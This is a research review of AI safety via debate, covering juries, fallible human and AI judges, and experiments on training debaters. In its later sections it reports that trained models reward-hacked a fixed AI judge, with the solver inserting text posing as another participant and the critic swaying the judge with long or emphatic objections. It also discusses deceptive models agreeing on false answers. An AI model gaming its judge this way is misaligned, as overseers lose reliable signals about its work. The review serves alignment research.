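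Jurors with different blind spots can do better. Suppose a jury has one member from each of three groups, and each group is always wrong on its own 5% of questions. If no two groups share a blind spot, the majority is never wrong. If the blind spots are independent, the majority is wrong on about 0.7% of questions, roughly a sevenfold improvement over one juror when questions are picked at random. But a debater who can find those questions and reach them in a debate can still win on all of them. Carro and colleagues say that, for this reason, Voudouris, Witte and Akata consider it crucial to test juries on the worst claims debaters could reach, and not only on average.

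It is hard to know in advance whether jurors will make different mistakes. People of different ages and professions may hold the same false belief about when to stop an experiment, and a unanimous verdict could be either correct or a shared error. Experimenters can measure how much jurors' errors overlap only on questions with known answers. Prover–estimator debate has the same problem because it relies on independent evidence to make arguments stable.

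Voudouris, Witte and Akata also left open whether to give confident jurors more weight, whether jurors should talk before they vote, and whether to mix people with AI models. Carro and colleagues have begun to test these choices.

### People who make mistakes while checking

Debate theory assumes that the verifier is an algorithm that applies the rules without error. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc drop this assumption in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. Their verifier is a person who examines a single model's claim, and the truth of the claim doesn't depend on what that person thinks.

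The person asks for details and checks them one at a time. Each passed check adds evidence. She accepts the claim when the evidence reaches a preset threshold, and rejects it as soon as a check fails or she runs out of rounds. Zhang and colleagues call a review (δ, γ)-certified if it accepts a false claim with probability at most δ and accepts a true one from an honest model with probability at least 1 − γ.

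These guarantees need two limits for every round, one on how often a correct check would pass a false claim and one on how often the person does the check incorrectly. The rounds need not be independent, but both limits must hold whatever has happened earlier in the conversation. The first limit comes from the structure of the task. For example, if a conference schedule has to meet J requirements and breaks at least one, correctly checking one requirement at random misses the problem with probability at most 1 − 1/J.

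More checks protect against false claims but give true claims more chances to fail. Suppose the person errs in 1% of checks, the model always answers adequately, and δ is 5%. If we conservatively add the 1% to the chance that a false claim passes each check, and reject a claim the first time it fails, we get the following results.

| Check | Chance of exposing a false claim, if done correctly | Passed checks needed | Chance that a true claim passes them all |
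|---|---|---|---|
| One of 20 requirements, at random | 5% | 74 | 48% |
| One of 4 requirements, at random | 25% | 11 | 90% |
| Freivalds' test of a matrix product | 50% | 5 | 95% |

Freivalds' test multiplies both the claimed product and the original matrices by a random column of zeros and ones, then compares the results. A wrong product passes at most half the time. In a similar example from Zhang and colleagues, which uses assumed values for mental effort, five such tests meet both targets, while multiplying the matrices directly with the same total effort does not. The opposite is true of the schedule with 20 requirements, where an organiser who read each requirement once would catch a conflict 99% of the time and approve a sound schedule 82% of the time, using 20 checks instead of 74.

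Their model of human reliability also includes expertise and fatigue. Splitting up a task spreads a fixed amount of effort over more checks, so it helps only if each piece becomes easy enough to compensate. Recursive debate also depends on small pieces being easier to judge. Zhang and colleagues cite 2020 experiments by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their rulings on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

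The theorem tolerates slips better than false beliefs. A person who always misreads one kind of room booking may make mistakes in only a small share of checks, but if the schedule's single conflict is of that kind, she will pass the schedule every time, however many requirements she samples. No useful limit then holds for that claim, and a prover with information about the weakness could put the conflict there. To apply the theorem, a developer would still need evidence that people make no such consistent mistakes on the checks in use. Zhang and colleagues tested their approach only in simulations with language models, which give no estimate of how often people make mistakes.

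### Leaving the judge less to decide

Jiang and colleagues accept that the judge is weak and try to give it fewer disputes to settle. In disagreement resolution, their alternative to debate, two models start with different answers but share the goal of finding the right one. In each round, both look for the crux, the premise or step behind their disagreement. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The discussion ends when they agree or run out of rounds. The judge then reads the discussion and gives a final answer.

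Their theory assumes that a judge nearly always accepts an answer on which the models agree. Leaving aside rare exceptions, the judge's accuracy is then

P(both right) + q · P(still disagree)

where q is the judge's chance of picking correctly between two competing answers. In an ordinary debate the models never agree, so accuracy is simply q. With a judge no better than a coin toss, disagreement resolution wins whenever the models are more likely to agree on the right answer than on the wrong one. If they agree on the right answer half the time, agree on the wrong one a quarter of the time and otherwise stay divided, accuracy is 62.5% instead of 50%. But a judge with q = 0.9 would drop from 90% to 72.5%, because she would accept the models' shared mistakes.

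In the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, judges were right 62.1% of the time with disagreement resolution and 49.2% with debate. The largest gain in any one condition was 27.5 points. However, debate was a weak baseline, because guessing at random between the two answers would have been right 50% of the time.

The method also relies more on the models being honest. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and say that their method and debate are similarly vulnerable to dishonest models. That seems too generous to disagreement resolution. Two copies of a deceptive model can agree on a false answer, which the judge will then usually accept, whereas debate at least rewards one of them for disagreeing. Disagreement resolution may help honest models with different strengths pool what they know, but it doesn't address the deceptive debaters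 that debate theory was meant to handle.

### Judge error as a problem for cognitive science

UK AISI's alignment team used the safety-case sketch to divide the problem among specialists. *UK AISI’s Alignment Team* describes how the team finds the gaps in a safety argument, restates them as questions in existing fields, and funds people in those fields to answer them. The team asked theorists to design a protocol in which the estimator can block questions that exploit human bias. It wanted experimenters to propose and test ways for people to judge subclaims during training.

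In August 2025, the Alignment Project, through which UK AISI funds outside research, published *Cognitive Science*, a list of questions for cognitive scientists. It treats systematic human error as a problem of mechanism design, meaning the choice of rules that get good results from imperfect participants. Some questions concern how to combine people's judgements, such as whether training would improve if more confident raters counted for more or if raters discussed an answer first. Others concern how much time a single rater should spend on each judgement and which questions to ask a stronger model. UK AISI also wanted trials of prover–estimator debate with human participants, and experiments on whether small changes to what people see can overturn a result. It also asked for a repeat of cross-examination, since human debate trials such as the one by Michael and colleagues had not used it.

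The questions about human error assume that somebody could in principle know how good each AI output is. This lets an experimenter count mistakes, but it excludes disputes in which people want different things. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal et al., 2026) lists contested values as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision, along with biased judgement, limited attention, limited expertise, and difficulty in reasoning about what would have happened otherwise. When informed people disagree about values, there may be no fact about whether the judge's decision belongs to the mistaken fraction ε.

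In January 2026 the government told the House of Lords that the Alignment Project would distribute up to £15 million (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026). That sum covers every field the project supports, from learning theory to cognitive science. UK AISI staff also helped organise a workshop proposed for the Cognitive Science Society's 2026 meeting. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues described the workshop as a "call to arms" and set aside time to explain how participants could get UK AISI funding.

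Some work on these questions has come from outside the programme. A Brazilian centre for AI governance and the Kairos Pathfinder Program funded Carro and colleagues, who ran the jury experiments. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) followed an earlier call to test people against adversarial arguments, and examined whether deliberate rhetorical strategies give one side an advantage when the right answer is known.

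## Tests of judge bias and of training against a fallible judge

The 2025 safety-case sketch holds only if people make few systematic errors, the AI judge rules as those people would, and the game rewards debaters for being right. Experiments published since then test parts of each condition. Some check whether a debate corrects people on questions they tend to get wrong. Others train debaters against a fixed AI judge to see whether they learn to solve problems or to fool the judge.

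### People who start out wrong

Carro and colleagues tested whether debate can correct a false belief the judge already holds. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as 3D-printed organs and exascale computing. For each topic they also wrote a general false belief that makes the false statements more plausible. For example, someone who thinks nobody ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will doubt that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and will think it more likely that the country explored the idea and dropped it.

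In each condition, about half the participants held the true general belief and half the false one. This let the experiment detect harm as well as benefit, because a debate can also talk people out of a correct belief. Each participant picked a statement, rated their confidence, read one debate and picked again. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of up to 100 words each and no hidden text to quote from. Judges in the consultancy condition could question the consultant.

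The team analysed 507 human judgements. The table gives the main results, with p-values adjusted for the number of tests.

| What judges went through | Right before | Right after | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate on the question they answered | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Debate on a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | 0.028 |
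| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |

Debate made people more accurate, while consultancy made them more confident but not more accurate. Chance may explain some of this contrast. The debate group finished nine points ahead of the consultancy group. The percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people, and with groups of that size chance would produce such a gap about one time in four. The debate group had also started ten points behind, below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of its 16-point gain may be a recovery from an unusually poor start.

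After the debate, some judges answered a different question on the same topic. For example, a judge who had read about the 1970s ban might have to decide whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions, but their data do not support this. These judges gave 52 right answers out of 89, and the adjusted p-value for doing better than chance is 1.0. Even without the adjustment, guessing would give a result at least this far from half right about one time in seven. Carro and colleagues also point out that these judges did about as well as those who answered the debated question, but the confidence interval for the difference runs from 13 points worse to 15 points better, so the experiment could have missed a large drop in accuracy.

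Confident verdicts were right more often. Across the debate and panel conditions, 61.3% of all verdicts after the debate were right, compared with 75% of those with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Counting only these confident verdicts would discard nearly three quarters of the total, and a quarter of those kept would still be wrong.

These results bear on the safety case's claim about people's systematic errors. They suggest that debate tends to move mistaken people in the right direction, but 42% of the judges were still wrong afterwards, and the safety case requires rulings that are almost always right. The accuracy figure doesn't transfer, because the safety case's judges would be more expert than Prolific participants and would rule on smaller questions. Domain experts also didn't check the statements, so the answer key may contain errors.

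### Familiar controversies and trusted machines

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people hold stronger views than on exascale computing. Half of the claims were true and half were false. The debaters could cite evidence, but the judges saw only the arguments, not the sources. Like Carro and colleagues, the team separated people with mainstream beliefs from sceptics.

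According to Carro and colleagues, debate also did better than consultancy in the COVID-19 study, but it helped people less than it did in their own study. The judges in the COVID-19 study started out more accurate and had less room to improve, so the smaller gain doesn't show that strong beliefs are harder to correct. They also judged more than one debate each, so an earlier debate could have influenced a later verdict. Rahman and colleagues repeated their test on 184 climate claims, but only with AI judges. Of those claims, 146 were true, so a judge who called every claim true would have scored 79%.

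In these debates the judge hears a case for each side and has no reason to favour either speaker. People who oversee a real system usually know what it has answered and that it is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied judges in this position in *Confirmation Bias*. They gave 106 British freelancers 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, a constructed language. The participants first gave a probability for each answer, then read GPT-4's answer, with a warning that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". After that, they spent about 20 minutes checking it online. Half also received six research questions from GPT-4 to guide their checking.

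The guided group was right on 73% of questions and the other group on 74%. GPT-4 alone was right on 75%, so a participant who accepted all its answers without checking would have done at least as well. Doing research even made people more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers, though less so than in its right ones. Their written explanations suggest this happened because many looked for something that contradicted the model, found nothing, and took this as confirmation. The guidance was partly at fault, because experts thought only 39% of the suggested research questions were likely to lead a layperson to the right answer.

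A pilot study with 192 people came closer to debate. All of them could question a weaker model, and half also read a short argument for each answer. People with the arguments were right 73% of the time, people without them 69% and the model alone 75%. The arguments may have helped a little, but people who read them did not do measurably better than they would have by trusting the model.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a language model had outperformed both the model and people on their own. On factual questions, participants did best when they didn't consult the model, and longer conversations were associated with more wrong answers. Difficult questions probably prompted longer conversations, so this doesn't show that talking to the model did harm. But it is consistent with people answering the questions they knew and deferring to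 the model on the rest. This strategy produces a good team score even if people detect none of the model's mistakes, and it stops helping once the model knows everything the person knows.

None of this work tested a debate with replies, and the null results apply only to the simple aids that Recchia and colleagues tried. But they did find a systematic error that the safety case has to consider, because the company's researchers would know that the datacentre agent's papers were nearly always sound and would expect each new one to be sound too. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight protocol did better than people who only heard a frontier model argue for the answer it believed.

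### AI judges with and without a false belief

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to eight language models. The table shows the results for six of them when they were not told what to believe.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
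| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

Debate clearly helped GPT-5.2 and clearly harmed the small open model Gemma. According to the abstract, debate can reduce accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy did drop with debate, but the drop was just short of statistical significance. Consultancy significantly lowered its accuracy, by nearly eight points. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The larger models probably knew most of these facts from training, so they had little to gain.

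The team also tried to give the models the beliefs that its human participants had, by instructing each judge to hold either the true or the false general belief. With the false belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% before the debate to 8% afterwards, and GPT-5.2's fell from 17% to 6%. With the true belief, every larger model became more accurate. So debate strengthened whichever belief Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 were told to hold. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the clearest exception, as its accuracy rose from 4% to 20% despite the false belief.

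For the safety case, the question is whether an AI judge agrees with people, which is different from whether it is accurate. A judge that is right 96% of the time is a poor stand-in for people who are right 58% of the time, even if a developer would rather have its verdicts. Similar average accuracy doesn't prove agreement either. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 51% across both beliefs, fairly close to the human figure, but only because it was right 93% of the time with a true belief and 8% with a false one. The experiment didn't pair individual models with individual people to check whether they gave the same verdicts. Carro and colleagues also warn that their instruction told judges both to respond from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons. Some judges may therefore have stuck to the assigned belief because they were following the instruction, not because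 they were biased.

### Small juries

Most of the gain in human judges' accuracy came from the debate rather than from voting, though voting gave the highest accuracy among the human conditions, which seems to support the theoretical case for juries. Carro and colleagues formed the voting panels afterwards by grouping individual verdicts. In the data they drew on, single judges were right 61.3% of the time after a debate, and majority votes were right 62.5% of the time. If three such judges made independent mistakes, their majority would be right about 67% of the time.

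Weighting votes by confidence did slightly better, at 65.3%. The percentages are consistent with a total of 72 panels, which would make the difference between the two rules about two panels after the debate. The difference was the same before the debate, so both rules gained equally. A difference this small is hardly enough to recommend giving confident jurors more weight.

Some participants discussed the question in small groups after reading the debate. Their accuracy had risen from 52.0% to 63.0% with the debate, and it was 62.2% after the discussion. When people instead discussed the question with two language models, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%. Both changes with discussion were within the range of chance.

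The AI juries show shared error more clearly because the team controlled what each juror believed. In half of the panels, a bare majority of jurors held the false belief, so majority voting could do little better than 50% unless the debate changed jurors' minds. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 reached 53.8%, and juries of seven were not significantly better than juries of three. When the three copies had to agree, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Jurors in the minority gave in far more often than jurors in the majority, whether or not they were right.

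Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven jurors drawn from several models, and made no significant difference in panels of seven identical models. In the mixed panels, jurors in a mistaken minority switched to the right answer more often than jurors in a correct minority abandoned it. But the team also gave the mixed jurors different demographic personas, so it cannot tell which kind of variety helped.

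These results answer some of the questions that Voudouris, Witte and Akata raised about juries. But the researchers chose the statements themselves, so the experiments don't show how juries do on the worst claims a debater could reach.

### Training debaters to win

In all of these experiments, the debaters were ordinary models instructed to argue. Training is a harder test because it makes a debater more likely to repeat a trick that wins. The safety case's claim about the game's incentives is that the truth still wins under training.

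*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported the first positive result from training debaters. An earlier attempt, in 2023, had not made verdicts significantly more accurate. Arnesen and colleagues had a model debate copies of itself about stories hidden from the judge, then trained it to prefer the kind of speech that won. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, co-author Julian Michael reported that debate was the only format they tested in which stronger speakers made the judge significantly more accurate. This supports the idea that the true answer tends to win. But each debater was assigned an answer to defend, and half the time it was the wrong one. Such training can make a model argue better but can't teach it to choose the right answer, which the safety case depends on.

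In a larger experiment at Google DeepMind, the model chose its own answer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) compared debate with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In RLAIF, an AI judge scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more common. The usual problem with this method is reward hacking, where the model learns to get high scores without doing the task well.

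In the comparison condition, Alice wrote a solution to a competition mathematics problem and the judge decided whether her final answer was right. In the debate condition, Bob wrote a critique of up to 150 words before the judge decided. A single model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both Alice and Bob. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged throughout. It ruled eight times on each solution. If it sided with Alice six times, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The team used the correct answers only to measure progress, except in a third condition, which rewarded Alice for being right and so gave an approximate upper limit on performance.

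| Training reward | Highest accuracy on new problems | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy falls while the reward keeps rising |
| AI judge after debate | 74.7% | Accuracy stays near its peak |
| The correct answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levels off |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the AI judge alone and the correct answers. This is a gain of only two points, and Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important. A developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, so can't know when to stop.

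They measured how well the judge held up with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FN are the numbers of right solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the numbers of wrong solutions that it accepts and rejects. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of 0. Accuracy can hide a judge's failure to reject wrong solutions. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 74 of these but also 24 of the 25 wrong ones. Its accuracy is 75%, but its MCC is only 0.08.

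Without an opponent, Alice steadily drove this score down. By 30% through training, about 90% of her solutions contained text written as if by another participant in the process, and the judge's written assessments became shorter and more superficial. With Bob in the game, the score held up much longer and this behaviour did not become dominant.

Some of the stability may come from slower learning. For the debate condition, the team cut the size of each training update to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train Alice to solve problems. These changes would delay reward hacking even if Bob's critiques were useless, though they less obviously explain the higher peak.

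The team also instructed Alice to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy peaked at about the same level as before. This slightly reduces the concern in the safety case that a model might hold back during training. But an instruction in a prompt is much easier to override than a goal the model has learned. Kenton and colleagues call the test relatively mild, and it gives no evidence about exploration hacking.

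### When the critic exploits the judge

Bob also learned to win without being right. In early runs without a word limit, his critiques grew longer and he won almost every debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post with the same title as the paper, report that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think that training with debate will probably produce a hacked judge unless the rules restrict the players. The word limit prevented this here, but it also makes it harder for Bob to explain a subtle mistake.

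Even with the limit, Bob learned to object to nearly everything. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, which he did often early in training but rarely by the end, because he gains only when Alice loses. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept this because the developer keeps only Alice's first answer, so in their view Bob can act like a defence lawyer, who makes the strongest case whatever the facts. They are less comfortable with his use of emphatic language and superficial complaints to sway the judge.

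In a similar experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss, Wells and colleagues found that the solver's accuracy in mathematics rose while the judge got worse. The critic learned to attack every solution harshly, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. The published runs covered one random starting point.

These findings are compatible because Alice learns from differences between rewards. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones, and Bob's attacks reduce these figures to 30% and 10%. If three quarters of Alice's solutions are right, the judge's accuracy falls from 85% to 45%. But a right solution still earns three times as much reward as a wrong one, so training still teaches Alice to look for right ones. The method fails if Bob's attacks work equally well against right and wrong solutions, as may have happened when he had no word limit.

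Kenton and colleagues suggest that Wells and colleagues saw more judge hacking because their model had almost mastered its easier problems before training began. They also think this led that team to restrict how long the model could reason. Alternatively, the word limit may explain the difference, since Bob also hacked the DeepMind judge when he could write without a limit. The cause remains uncertain because the experiments used different models, problems and rules.

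In a further test, Kenton and colleagues kept the judge fixed and used the correct answers to train Bob, the critic, first to say whether Alice's solution was right and then to convince the judge of the truth. He learned the first task well but made slow progress on the second. So an honest critic can recognise a mistake and still fail to get the judge to accept it, perhaps because the judge rarely changes its mind or its verdicts are too noisy to learn from. The completeness theorems assume that this doesn't happen.

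The number of useful turns also depended on how weak the judge was. When Kenton and colleagues prevented the judge from reasoning before it ruled and kept its answers below fifty words, it became easier to fool. With this judge, letting Alice reply to Bob raised her accuracy almost to the level she reached with the normal judge. With the normal judge, a reply made no difference, just as Elasky and colleagues had found when they removed rebuttals from debates between untrained models. Even where the reply helped, Bob invented flaws and Alice answered with accusations, though the team had hoped they would argue differently.

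### How much the opponent needs to learn

Elasky and colleagues studied debate as a source of training rewards but did not train a model with them. They present their work as a test of one condition of the safety case, that debate gives a weaker judge a more accurate signal. Where debate helped, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions and rejected correct ones about as often as before. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) later added mathematics problems and concluded that the judge must be above some threshold of ability for debate to help. Irving and Askell had guessed at a similar threshold for people in 2019, but the evidence so far comes only from AI judges.

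These critics were not trained to win. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, used a cheaper substitute for full training to test whether training a critic is worthwhile. For each of 28 problems in coding, visual puzzles and formal mathematics, the team generated 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. It then imitated the pressure of training by selecting the solution that did best before the judge out of a sample of ten or twenty, and compared it with a randomly chosen one.

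Choosing the solutions that the judge preferred lowered accuracy on the coding problems. Adding an ordinary critic reversed this effect, and also choosing the most effective critiques made no measurable difference. If this holds generally, most of the benefit comes from having any critic, and competition between two improving players adds little.

Kenton and colleagues came to the opposite view. In their preliminary runs, a critic that stayed the same throughout training did no better than no critic. Both results could be right, because picking the best of ten or twenty solutions applies much less pressure than a long training run, which gives Alice time to learn what a fixed critic misses. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't reveal tricks that work across many questions, and that its estimates are too noisy to rule out a small benefit from a better critic.

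### Whose judgement the AI judge represents

The safety-case sketch requires comparing the AI judge's rulings with people's, but none of the training experiments did this. They scored the judge against the correct answers to math problems, coding problems, or questions about a story.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton go further and expect developers to use current AI systems, not people, to judge the training of the next generation. A single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, which is far too much for anyone to read quickly. People would instead design the rules, audit the results and revise the protocol. Developers would no longer need to show that the AI judge agrees with people, but they would have to show that it is right and that the people auditing it would notice if it were wrong. The performance of the freelancers who checked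 GPT-4's answers gives reason to doubt that auditors would notice.

### The questions that trained debaters would choose

Irving's proposal for tolerating systematic errors depends on how often the judge is wrong about questions that trained debaters put to it. The experiment by Kenton and colleagues comes closest to measuring this, because they repeatedly tested the judge on arguments from debaters who were learning to beat it. But the judge was an AI model, and the problems came from a fixed collection. Bob could choose which part of a solution to attack, but he couldn't split it into subclaims and steer the debate to the one the judge was most likely to get wrong.

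Nobody has made the same measurement with people. Carro et al. and Recchia et al. used questions that researchers had picked, and no debater in their studies had learned from earlier verdicts. To test this directly, researchers would train debaters on a recursive protocol in a field with known answers, collect the subclaims on which their debates end, and give those to human judges. The debaters that Guan and Hou trained on prover–estimator debate never became good enough to provide such subclaims.

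For tasks without known answers, such as open-ended research, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a stronger AI judge, kept out of training, in place of the correct answers. This could reveal debaters that have learned to fool the weaker judge specifically. It would miss mistakes that both judges make, and models with similar training are likely to share some.
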